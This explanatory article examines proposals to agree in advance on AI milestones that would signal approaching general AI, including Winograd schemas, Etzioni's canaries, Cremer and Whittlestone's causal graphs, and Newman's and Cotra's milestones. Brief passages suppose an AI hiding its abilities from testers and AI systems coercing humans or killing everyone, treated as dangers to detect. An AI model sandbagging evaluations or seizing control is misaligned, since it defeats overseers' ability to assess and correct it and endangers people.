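# Agreeing in advance on AI milestones as warning signs of general AI

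## What it means to commit to an AI milestone in advance

An AI milestone is a specific achievement by an AI system that people can judge to have happened or not, such as beating the world chess champion or reaching a stated score on a test. Some researchers propose that sceptics and believers name in advance the milestones that would show that general AI is close. General AI (often called AGI, for artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Supporters hope that a sign chosen in advance will be harder to explain away. Critics doubt that people will ever agree on a sign, and some think that publishing one would make it useless.

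A prediction from 2017 came close to being such a commitment. At a conference, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed a panellist from the audience to name a feat that AI would not manage within two years, and the panellist picked Winograd schemas. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" the suitcase. A program that guesses is right half the time, and people are right about 95% of the time. The panellist put recent programs at 50% to 60% and felt confident that none would reach 80% or 90%. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) mentions a result of up to 70% within months.

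*A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018) reported 61.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences and a previous best of 52.8%, so the 70% presumably came from another set. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists 72.5% on the standard set in May 2019, 89.0% on a related set in June and 90.1% on the standard set in November. If the conference took place in early 2017, as seems likely, the panellist was right by a few months.

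But as Yudkowsky tells it, the prediction covered only the score, not what anyone should conclude about general AI if a program reached 80% in 2018, so nobody would have had to change their mind.

### The parts of a commitment

An advance commitment is a public statement, made before anyone reaches a milestone, of what one will believe or do if someone reaches it. A complete version of the panellist's prediction might have read like this (the wording and numbers are invented):

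> If a program scores 80% or more on unpublished Winograd schemas before January 2019, in a test that the organisers of the Winograd competition run, I will raise my probability of general AI within ten years from 20% to 43%. I would expect general AI to come at least five years after that score, and I would move half my group to safety research during the first year.

That statement includes an event, a judge, a change of belief of a stated size, a lead time and a response. Real predictions usually lack several of these.

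Even the event and the judge are easy to get wrong. In December 2016 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question, *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016), on whether there would be significant progress. The 72 forecasters gave it a 33% chance, and in June 2018 the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous". This was probably because there was no 2018 contest to judge, as the challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016, according to Kocijan and colleagues.

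A judge also needs some authority over the test itself. Marking answers to Winograd schemas is trivial, but checking that the sentences obey the design rules is harder. One rule was that simple word association must not give the answer away, and a later check found that 37 of the 273 standard sentences (13.6%) broke it. The word "unpublished" in the invented commitment matters too, because published questions and their answers may have been in a program's training data, a problem known as contamination. A private test would have been feasible, since Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original schemas, kept 60 in reserve.

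The part of a commitment that people most often leave out is how reaching the milestone would change their beliefs. At a conference in 2012, a researcher asked the designers of the Winograd test whether a program's passing it would alone convince them that the program was intelligent. A commitment has to include an answer to that question, preferably with a number.

Lead time is the interval between a milestone and the event it warns of. It matters most for milestones that come before general AI and on which many later advances depend. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni calls these canaries, after the birds that miners took underground. A commenter in the forum thread *New article from Oren Etzioni* noted that if general AI would follow soon after these milestones are reached, people should start worrying well before then. Estimates of lead time can be very short. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives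 on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 described a similar path, from coding tools to systems that do AI research by themselves. One researcher, at a leading AI company, thought that a model really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. On that view, a coding milestone gives hardly any warning of automated research, whatever it may indicate about general AI.

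The response to a milestone has to fit into the time between the milestone and general AI. If the sign comes one year ahead, a three-year research programme will finish too late. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who plans to wait until general AI is closer should already have a schedule of what to start and how long before it arrives. He suspects that people who plan to wait without such a schedule are procrastinating.

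### Beliefs, actions and kinds of milestone

A commitment to an AI milestone can be about belief, such as "If X happens, I will think general AI is likely within ten years," or about action, such as "If X happens, we will stop training." Neither kind implies the other. A forecaster can raise her estimate from 20% to 43% without changing how she spends her week. A company can promise to stop training once a model gives real help with making a pathogen without having a view on when general AI will arrive, because that capability is dangerous either way. The if-then commitments that some AI developers have published are promises about action.

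A commitment to change one's beliefs is harder to check than a commitment to act. Outsiders can usually see whether a company stopped training, but they have to rely on a researcher's own report of whether her beliefs changed. A belief commitment is therefore close to unenforceable unless it includes a number.

Many proposals sit somewhere between the two. Field and colleagues defined a "red line" for their interviewees as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response by developers or governments. That is a commitment about action with the actor and the action left blank. Their interviewees split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, while almost all of them favoured measures to increase transparency. (The sample is small and partly self-selected: the team invited 182 researchers.)

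The event can be a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or something that happens in the world. The 2017 panel chose one of each, a score on the Winograd test and a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. A score is quick to check, but it is evidence about general AI only if a further claim is true, in this case that a program needs common sense to get the pronouns right. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped to build the Winograd test, judge in retrospect that it was easy to evaluate but not an adequate test of common-sense reasoning. They see a general tension between making a test easy to mark and making it definitive. Benchmarks are also subject to Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

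The dishwasher milestone is closer to what people care about, but it is much harder to judge whether it has been met. People would have to agree on whose kitchen to use, how many loads the robot must manage, and whether a chipped saucer counts as a failure. Real-world milestones can also be met by a fluke. "A computer writes a published book" was met in 1984 by *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a volume of mostly nonsensical prose by a program called Racter. The book probably wouldn't have been published if a person had written it.

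### What counts as general AI

A commitment about general AI also needs a definition of general AI, and there are several. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". They placed ChatGPT and Gemini at "Emerging", but did not specify which tasks, or how many, a system must master to count as general. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, whether artificial or natural.

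Definitions of general AI vary partly because people use the term for different purposes. An economist cares about which work a system can take over, and a cognitive scientist cares about whether it learns flexibly. Some definitions set a threshold, and others use a scale. The term's meaning has also changed over time. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A robot's ability to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, once a popular test, would be irrelevant under the last definition.

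Small differences in wording may change forecasts a great deal. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers in which one group gave a 50% chance that, within 44 years, unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group, asked about the full automation of all occupations, gave the same chance within 121 years. Some of that gap may not come from the definition, because the second group was first asked about a series of individual occupations, and a commenter on the essay suspected that this pushed the final date back. Either way, two people who commit to "general AI within ten years" may be predicting events decades apart.

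### How much a milestone should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Prior odds are the odds a person holds before the news, and posterior odds are the odds she should hold after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the milestone if general AI is near divided by its probability if general AI is far off.

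A hypothetical researcher gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. She names a milestone and a deadline. She thinks some system has a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by the deadline if general AI is coming within the ten years, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. If a system reaches the milestone by the deadline, her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

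With the same numbers, she also commits to lowering her probability if the deadline passes before the milestone is reached. The ratio is then 0.4 / 0.8, or one half, so her odds drop to 1 to 8 and her probability to 11%.

Suppose instead that she had picked a milestone with a 60% chance of being reached if general AI is near and a 55% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 1.09, so success raises her estimate from 20% to 21%. Even if the feat is difficult, expensive and widely reported, she should learn almost nothing from it, because it was about as likely either way. Yudkowsky interprets the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in roughly this way. Some people had expected that a computer chess champion would require progress towards general AI. He thinks they mostly learned that narrow techniques are enough to win at chess.

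The 60% and the 20% are both judgements, because general AI has never arrived and there is no record of how often any milestone preceded it. People tend to skip the second figure. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins summarises a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on how well experts forecast politics. Few of the experts spontaneously considered how likely an event would be if their own understanding of the world were wrong. When events surprised them, the more open-minded experts, whom Tetlock called foxes, moved about 59% of the distance that Bayes' rule prescribes. The hedgehogs, who had a greater need for settled answers, moved 19%, and in some exercises they moved the wrong way. In the invented case, where the rule prescribes a move from 20% to 43%, a fox would end up at about 33% and a hedgehog at about 24%. AI researchers may do better than political experts.

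### Why the numbers come first

She could do the same calculation after the milestone has been reached, but by then she knows the outcome and may misremember what she used to think. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* compared what participants had expected before an outcome with what they later recalled expecting, and found that their recall had shifted towards the outcome by an estimated 7.2 points on the rating scale. The same participants rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew it, which is the reverse of the "I knew it all along" feeling usually associated with hindsight bias. But the memory error alone matters here, because a misremembered prior or likelihood would make her calculation wrong.

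Scientists address this with preregistration, which means putting hypotheses on record before running the experiment. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* recommends it to guard against hindsight bias and forgetting, and because it lets colleagues see whether an explanation passed its test or had to be revised afterwards.

Other failures have more to do with pride than with memory. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe two defences forecasters use when their predictions seem to have failed: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. Vague language makes both easier, since "might happen" can mean any probability from 10% to 90%. They propose "reputational bets", in which opposing camps agree before seeing the data how they will adjust their confidence. They "suspect" that such contests make people more careful about what they claim,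 but this is partly conjecture.

People who argue about AI usually accuse the sceptics of moving the goalposts by denying, once a milestone has been reached, that it ever meant what was claimed for it. Believers can move them too. They can call a feat the decisive sign when nobody had listed it beforehand, or keep their probability estimate at 20% after a missed deadline should have lowered it to 11%.

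Discounting a milestone after a machine reaches it can be reasonable. Yudkowsky, who is no sceptic about general AI, partly defends people who do this. He argues that the first impressive tasks machines accomplish will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so it is normal to discover that a simple trick was enough. Likelihoods can account for this if they are stated early enough. The chance of passing by a simple trick is a large part of the second likelihood, which is 20% in the invented case. A researcher who wrote down 20% has already allowed for tricks, so she can't deduct them again when a machine reaches the milestone unless she learns something she had no way to allow for, such as that the answers had leaked.

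One critic of the Winograd test committed himself in advance. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Kocijan and colleagues print the email and concede that he was right. Hofstadter gave no number, but he clearly thought programs were likely to succeed without understanding, and he said so eight years before they reached 90%. If someone had first raised this objection in December 2019, it might have been just as correct, but nobody could have told it from an excuse.

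## The case for agreeing on warning signs in advance

People want to name warning signs in advance for different reasons, and a sign that suits one purpose can be nearly useless for another. Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, used his canaries to argue that it was too early to worry. The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone wanted canaries so that governments and the public could start preparing sooner. Others hope that an agreed sign would change the minds of people who would otherwise explain it away.

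### Canaries as a reason to wait

Etzioni (2016) wrote in MIT Technology Review that the available data did not support predictions of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in the foreseeable future. In 2020 he asked in the same magazine what would alert people that superintelligence was near. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints the whole article with a critic's replies between the paragraphs. Etzioni explained his motive in October 2020 in an interview with the philosopher John Etchemendy, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He was tired of saying that human-level AI was a long way off and hearing that it could happen in five years, and he wanted something more empirical to argue about.

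A canary had to come before human-level AI, so Etzioni ruled out the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person conversing with it can't tell it from a human. He thought a machine that truly passed would already have reached human level. He also ruled out games, because people did most of the work. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat human champions at Go, he credited the team that had framed the problem and designed the solution.

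His first canary is a program that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager who wants to be independent of her parents, for example, decides to learn to drive, signs up for lessons, notices that she is bad at parallel parking, and works out what is wrong with her angle. In Etzioni's view, machines could do none of this. People chose the problem, labelled the data and defined success, and the program only found the statistical patterns. Etzioni compared such programs to baby penguins, which can't fish for themselves and eat fish that their parents have caught and chewed. Etchemendy thought this canary was the best of them.

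The second is a self-driving car that drives as well as a person, including in odd situations such as a wheelchair user crossing the road. Limited self-driving cars wouldn't count, though Etzioni was happy to see them on the road once they reduced accidents. The third is an AI doctor. Programs could already read medical images with superhuman accuracy, but a doctor also has to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. The fourth is a limited Turing test, a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Etzioni tried a Winograd schema on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Alexa couldn't answer when he said that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do.

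These are events, but Etzioni did not say who would judge whether they had happened, and people could argue for years about whether a car drives as well as a person. He wrote that after a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design robust off-switches and to identify red lines that AI should not cross. He did not say how long that would be, and critics soon replied that his canaries would collapse too late.

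Etzioni's argument rests mostly on canaries that are still alive. He told Etchemendy that if the signs didn't appear, human-level AI would remain hypothetical and decades or even centuries away. How reassuring a living canary is depends on how long before general AI it would normally collapse. The invented researcher from earlier gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the canary would have collapsed by now if general AI is coming that soon, and a 5% chance if it isn't. The canary is then much more likely to be alive if general AI is further off (95% against 10%), so seeing it alive should cut her estimate from 20% to under 3%. But if she thinks the canary usually collapses only in the last few years, and so lowers the 90% to 30%, her estimate falls only to 16%. Etzioni's reassurance therefore depended on the canaries collapsing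 well before general AI arrives, which he assumed without arguing for it.

Etzioni also argued against preparing before a canary collapsed. Some theorists held that a catastrophe as large as human extinction deserves preparation even if it is very unlikely. He compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong could be eternal. The same reasoning would support obeying an imaginary god who punishes every Christian act, so it can justify anything. He preferred to work on problems that AI was already causing, such as its effects on employment and discrimination in credit scoring and criminal sentencing, though he told Etchemendy that he wasn't recommending complete complacency. The critic answered that the chance of general AI arriving soon is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's wager, and larger than the chance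 of a house fire, for which people buy insurance.

The canaries do improve on plain scepticism in one respect. The claim that superintelligence is far off is very hard to test, but Etzioni listed four developments that would show general AI to be closer than he thought, and his opponents could hold him to that list.

### Mapping which capabilities depend on which

Etzioni chose his canaries by judgement. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a procedure for finding them, which they had first presented at a workshop as *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020). They were responding to an old difficulty in regulating technology: its effects are hard to foresee before people use it, and by the time they are obvious it may be too late to change them. They thought existing forecasts gave little help. Surveys ask experts when AI will reach some level, but the answers don't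 show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. Projects that track AI progress record many measures without identifying which matter most.

Their method assumes that capabilities arrive in sequence and that some of them unlock many others. In human evolution, they suggest, a musical protolanguage may have made grammar possible. In AI, networks with many layers and a training method called stochastic gradient descent arguably enabled unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Someone who had known how much depended on those techniques could have anticipated the later advances.

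The organisers first choose an event to warn of, which can be as broad as human-level AI or as narrow as cheap software for manipulating voters. They then ask experts what stands in the way. Cremer and Whittlestone would ask a machine-learning researcher about the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist which human abilities machines still lack. They advise against asking the machine-learning researcher to list the milestones on the way to human-level AI, because that question doesn't draw on her expertise. Each limitation becomes a milestone, so "programs can't learn continually" turns into "a program learns continually". For human-level AI they would also invite philosophers, evolutionary biologists and specialists in animal cognition, since some of these people know the order in which mental abilities develop in animals. Interviews could produce a first list, and a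 larger survey could then check which items most experts accept.

Next, the experts draw a causal graph, in which the milestones are points, or nodes, connected by arrows. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. A group can choose a stricter meaning, such as that B is impossible without A. The experts can draw separate graphs and merge them in a mediated discussion, or build one together and vote where they disagree. Cremer and Whittlestone don't require numbers on the arrows. They think numbers might give a false impression of certainty on a question as broad as human-level AI.

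Finally, the experts pick the canaries. A node qualifies if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck, meaning that some important milestone can be reached only through it. The experts and organisers have to decide how many arrows are enough.

An imaginary example about voter manipulation shows how specific the result could be. The organisers would interview people who run online influence campaigns, because they know the obstacles. The interviewees might report that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Experts on language software and on how children and animals acquire language would then map what a more convincing bot requires. The graph might point to sentiment analysis, software's ability to detect the feeling in a piece of text, which would give regulators a specific area of research to watch. Cremer and Whittlestone did not carry out these interviews.

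### What the trial produced

For human-level AI, they did have interviews. Cremer had asked 25 experts in fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience what prevented current methods from reaching "high-level machine intelligence". The paper defines this as AI that performs like an average adult on the key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. That is probably a lower bar than matching people across nearly all cognitive work. The interviews yielded 34 milestones, from grammar to conscious perception.

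Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the arrows themselves, without the experts, and they describe the graph as far from definitive. They took three candidate canaries from it:

- **Representations that allow variable binding.** A system breaks what it perceives into separate, abstract parts and attaches symbols to them, so that it can reuse the parts elsewhere. They thought grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all depend on this.
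- **Flexible memory.** A system stores knowledge in a form that it can recognise, retrieve and update in new situations.
- **Positing unobservables.** A system uses concepts for things that nobody can see in a scene, such as a number or another person's intention.

A smaller version of their graph shows how the selection works. It has five nodes: compact representations, flexible memory, reinterpretation of old data, continual learning, and coping with brittle environments, where a reward may come long after the action that earned it. There are four arrows:

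- compact representations → flexible memory
- flexible memory → reinterpretation of old data
- flexible memory → continual learning
- flexible memory → coping with brittle environments

The arrows come from Cremer and Whittlestone's own reasoning. A system has to compress what it perceives before it can store it efficiently. It can't reinterpret old data or keep learning from new data unless it can retrieve and change what it has stored. In a brittle environment, it has to remember what it did long enough to connect the action with the reward.

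Flexible memory is the canary by arrow count, because it has three outgoing arrows, while compact representations has one and the other nodes have none. It is also a bottleneck, because the last three nodes can be reached only through it.

But compact representations is a bottleneck too, and if the experts count everything downstream, it leads to four milestones, while flexible memory leads to three. It would give an earlier but less reliable warning, because progress could still stall before anyone achieved flexible memory. The choice could also change if one expert persuaded the group that compact representations help directly with continual learning and with brittle environments. Compact representations would then have three outgoing arrows, the same number as flexible memory. Cremer and Whittlestone expect this kind of revision as research advances. They didn't have to choose in their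 trial, because they put both milestones on the list.

The trial shows that two researchers can turn interviews into a short list. It doesn't show whether 25 experts would have drawn similar arrows, which is the harder part if the aim is agreement. The three candidates also aren't specific enough yet to serve as milestones. Experts might disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot that saves notes between conversations has flexible memory, so someone would still have to write a test and appoint a judge.

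Memory has so far been a fairly good guess about what would remain difficult. In 2023, and again in 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman listed long-term memory among the abilities that language models lacked. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, named "flexible long-term memory" as an area where AI agents still lagged behind people. These writers belong to overlapping circles, so their judgments are not fully independent. A capability can also be hard to achieve without the others depending on it. Language models have become good at several abilities on the list, including mathematical reasoning, while these writers still found the models' memory poor.

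### How many false alarms to accept

The experts will get some warning signs wrong. Cremer and Whittlestone argue that it is better to watch a few false positives than to miss a change that affects all of society, so they suggest a low threshold for adding a milestone to the list.

A rough calculation with invented figures supports monitoring candidate warning signs. Suppose monitoring a candidate costs $1 million, and missing a real warning sign would do $100 million of avoidable damage. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the candidate has more than a 1 in 100 chance of being real, and most plausible candidates would meet that threshold.

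Cremer and Whittlestone take seriously the objection that a wrong map could waste money and draw attention away from more important issues. They reply that governments will set priorities anyway. Without a map, officials would either not plan ahead at all or rely on the hunches of individual scholars, which they expect to be wrong more often than a structured group judgement. That seems plausible, but as they acknowledge, finding out requires trying the method and tracking its accuracy.

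The argument works best when the response is cheap. If responding to a canary meant halting a project at a cost of $50 million, the chance that the warning was real would have to exceed 50%, and few of the 34 milestones could meet that standard. Cremer and Whittlestone mostly suggest cheaper responses, such as software that flags new publications relevant to a canary, forecasting platforms that predict when someone will reach it, and early planning for unemployment if the canary concerns jobs.

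They also want the public to have more say. They think a small group of powerful people currently shapes the effects of AI, and that citizens know less about what is coming than developers do. A canary would give citizens and experts something specific to discuss while there was still time to influence it. They point to Taiwan, where the government has consulted citizens openly on complex questions of technology policy. All of this can start as soon as the experts have picked a canary, whereas Etzioni would have waited until AI reached one. There is some risk that identifying the obstacles clearly could speed AI up by helping the people trying to overcome them.

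### Getting sceptics to commit

A warning sign can change the minds of people who doubt that general AI is near only if they accepted it as a sign beforehand. A long list of possible signs is a poor tool for persuasion because a doubter can accept that regulators should watch 34 capabilities and remain unconvinced when a system achieves one of them.

Newman (2023), in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, describes the cycle that such an agreement would have to break. Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, and someone else writes a program that passes it. Because people can see how the program works, they decide that the test never required intelligence. Then they look for another test and complain about moving goalposts. If a sceptic had written down what a pass would mean to her, she could still change her mind, but she would have to say why. The penalty would be a loss of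 reputation, as in the bets between rival camps that Tetlock and his colleagues proposed.

Newman's own aim is more modest than binding anyone. AI companies announce something new almost constantly, and he thinks that milestones set in advance help people ignore the announcements that don't matter. He wants a good milestone to meet four conditions:

- It is clear and easy to evaluate.
- It indicates a real effect on the economy and society.
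- It measures the thing people care about and not a stand-in for it.
- Nobody can meet it by a fluke or a trick.

The third condition excludes the bar exam. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could pass it without the memory and reliability that practising law requires. Newman thinks such stand-ins for real work tend to be unexpectedly easy for machines because everything needed for the answer fits on the page. He therefore prefers real work as a test, and he notes that self-driving cars took longer than people expected, while chess and exams took less time.

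Milestones based on real work have their own problem, because using AI for the work changes what is left to measure. Newman considered measuring what share of the open requests on public software projects an AI system could complete, such as the 1,654 then open on LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications. But once AI can handle the easy requests, people will use it to clear them, and only the requests it can't handle will remain open. The score would stay near zero however good the systems became. Newman calls such milestones self-polluting. A friend suggested counting the closed requests that AI had completed without help, which avoids the problem but gives a late and noisy signal.

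He said that only two of his candidates seemed to meet every condition: excelling at the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is an odd choice, since he warns elsewhere about self-contained contests like it. The laundry test is better specified than the dishwasher milestone of 2017. The robot must manage in several real homes that neither it nor its developers have seen, with about as much help from the owner as a house-sitter would get. A sceptic could agree to that test, but a robot that passed it might do little else well, so the result may not be a reason for her to revise her view of general AI.

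### Choosing signs on which people already differ

Two years later, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), Newman started from the disagreement, writing the slowest and fastest stories he could defend and looking for observable differences between them. In the slow story, models keep improving at tidy problems with clear answers but struggle with messy ones, and by 2035 AI is about as much a part of daily life as the smartphone. In the fast story, AI takes over a growing share of the work of improving AI. Even then, Newman could hardly imagine general AI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breaks. He defined general AI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

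This is a sensible way to find high likelihood ratios, because it leaves out events that would be expected on either the fast or the slow path, such as a better score on a coding test. Newman's indicators include reasoning models improving at tasks without clear right answers, people using AI agents for longer and longer tasks, continued geometric growth in data centre spending, and at least one breakthrough a year. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Slow and unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that general AI was not close.

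Newman named signs that would point in either direction and gave dates, which few people in this debate do. But some of his wording was vague. One indicator was whether OpenAI's model o3 would consistently "wow" people after its release, and two readers could easily disagree about that. He also suspected that the most important sign, how much AI was speeding up AI research, would be visible only inside the leading companies.

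By early 2026 people were disputing whether general AI had already arrived. The policy analyst Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically general AI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine. But she thought the dispute showed that the term was too vague to be worth fighting over, since readers take phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" to mean very different things. She called for clearer milestones and proposed one, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

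Nobody can plausibly claim that a self-sufficient population of AI systems already exists. The systems would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, etch chips and put up buildings to house them, all without human help. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She expected many people who say that general AI is already here to find that forecast crazy. She was pleased about this because the milestone had revealed a disagreement that the word "AGI" was hiding. The milestone also bears directly on the danger that concerns her, because AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

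As a warning sign, though, the milestone has two large drawbacks. It would come very late, and nobody can observe it directly, because it is defined by what would happen if everyone died. Cotra addresses both in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. She concedes that weaker milestones will probably be more useful for policy and suggests tracking how many people the AI systems still need. She guesses that the number is tens of millions today. If it fell to a few thousand, AI systems would need to coerce or recruit only a small group. Researchers could try to estimate the number, but nobody has yet produced the detailed map of the supply chain that they would need.

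The debate also shows roughly what an advance commitment between opponents would look like. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median estimate of 50 years. He expects companies to prefer cheaper specialised machines and to keep people for the last 1% of each job, so a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would move him towards Cotra's view. Cotra would lengthen her timeline for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. But her commitment covers only part of her forecast, because she also thinks a superintelligent system might skip robots and design tiny self-copying machines, and slow progress in robotics wouldn't count against that. Neither says how far their probabilities would move.

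### Giving officials cover to act

An official who restricts a profitable technology because of a disputed danger will take the blame if the danger never appears. She would be less exposed to blame if most experts, including some who opposed her, had agreed beforehand on what would justify the restriction. She could then point to that agreement instead of having to win the scientific argument during a crisis.

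The closest proposal to this is a short forum post, *An ‘AGI Emergency Eject Criteria’ consensus could be really useful*. It calls for at least 70% of AI researchers to agree on what an AI system would have to demonstrate before they would support a complete halt to AI development. Its author thinks a halt would need governments' help, and that governments probably wouldn't act without such a consensus. Since agreement takes time to build, researchers should start before they need it.

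The post also suggests that companies could use the criteria in the laboratory by trying to build small, harmless systems that show the agreed properties. To take an invented example, if researchers had agreed that hiding abilities from testers was grounds for a halt, a company could test under controlled conditions whether a small model would learn to do that. A positive result might reveal the danger before anyone built a system powerful enough to do harm.

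No criterion can reach 70% support if more than 30% of researchers would not support a halt under any circumstances. One commenter on the post thought that many leading researchers would give that answer, and that the main benefit of asking would be to show ordinary citizens that some of the people building AI could imagine no result that would make them stop. The commenter expected citizens to be horrified. On this view, the question is worth asking even if no agreement follows. An agreement about when to stop can also easily look like permission to continue until then. Another commenter, who supported the idea, warned that everyone might carry on uninterrupted until the criteria were met.

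A 2023 proposal for a public alarm is meant for a much wider audience. It builds on Yudkowsky's idea of a fire alarm, which makes it common knowledge that action is due and socially safe. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. People often ignore a real threat because they are afraid of looking foolish, and an alarm gives them an excuse to react. The proposed alarm is modeled on the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to summarize arms control, international relations and weapons development as a number of minutes before midnight. The clock still made the news in 2023, 76 years after it was created.

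The alarm would be loud, easy for the media to report and simple enough to express as a single number, probably the year in which experts expect general AI. ARC Evals, which later became METR, was already developing tests of whether models were becoming dangerous, but those tests were for AI companies and didn't reach the public. The proposal requires a one-sentence definition of the event the date refers to, but doesn't specify the event.

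Such a clock might well get attention, but it would not bind anyone. Its keepers would move the date when their judgement changed, and sceptics who distrusted them could ignore the change. A milestone such as a robot doing the laundry is harder to dismiss, because people who distrust each other can all see whether it has happened. The clock would be more useful for spreading an agreement than for creating one. Its keepers could, for instance, publish in advance which milestones would move the date and by how much.

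### Investors

None of these proposals includes a commitment for investors. Etzioni wrote for a general audience, and the public alarm is meant for one. Cremer and Whittlestone address policymakers, citizens and research organisations, and the stopping criteria are for AI companies and governments. Newman comes closest, because growing capital spending is one of his indicators, but he treats it as evidence of available computing power and the big companies' confidence. He doesn't discuss what should make an investor change course. Cotra and Lee discuss how profitable it would be to automate chip factories, but they don't advise the people who would pay for it.

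There is a case for including investors, who already use agreed milestones in other fields. Drug developers, for example, often receive funding in stages, as their trials reach results specified in the contract. A fund could commit in advance to releasing its next payment to an AI company only if the company's systems had reached a stated level of reliability, or to demanding an outside safety audit once they could do a stated share of AI research. The terms would then be settled before excitement about a new result made them awkward to propose.

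But the case is weaker for investors than for officials. A milestone that gives an official reason to slow AI development may give an investor reason to buy, because it suggests that the technology will be worth more. Investors also profit by acting before others are convinced, and they lose that advantage if they wait for a sign that everyone accepts. The argument probably applies best to pension funds and insurers, whose managers have to justify their decisions to other people and, like officials, could cite an agreed milestone to do so.

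## The case that no agreed warning sign will come

An agreed milestone protects an official or a fund manager only if other people still accept it when a system reaches it. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is probably the best-known argument that they won't. He accepts that there will be evidence, but thinks all of it will be open to dispute until general AI is running, so people will never be able to say it is close without worrying about how they look.

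He was criticizing a plan he thought many researchers held without stating it, which was to start working on safety only after some unspecified event showed that general AI was near. Some of his arguments apply only to that plan, but others also count against naming a sign in advance.

### Smoke in the waiting room

The essay begins with an experiment from *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968), in which the researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. If students in groups of three acted independently, all three would stay silent only 1.6% of the time (0.25³), so more than 98% of groups should have reported it. Only three of the eight groups did. One of those 24 students reported the smoke in the first four minutes and three had by the end, according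 to figures copied from the paper by a commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, a 2021 reply to Yudkowsky.

One of the ten students who sat with two actors told to show no concern reported the smoke. The other nine stayed for the full six minutes and kept working on their forms, according to the experimenters' account in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*. The samples are tiny, but the broader finding that bystanders inhibit one another seems solid. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* says it has been verified many times and cites a review of 105 studies, though that review covers emergencies with a victim, not ambiguous smoke.

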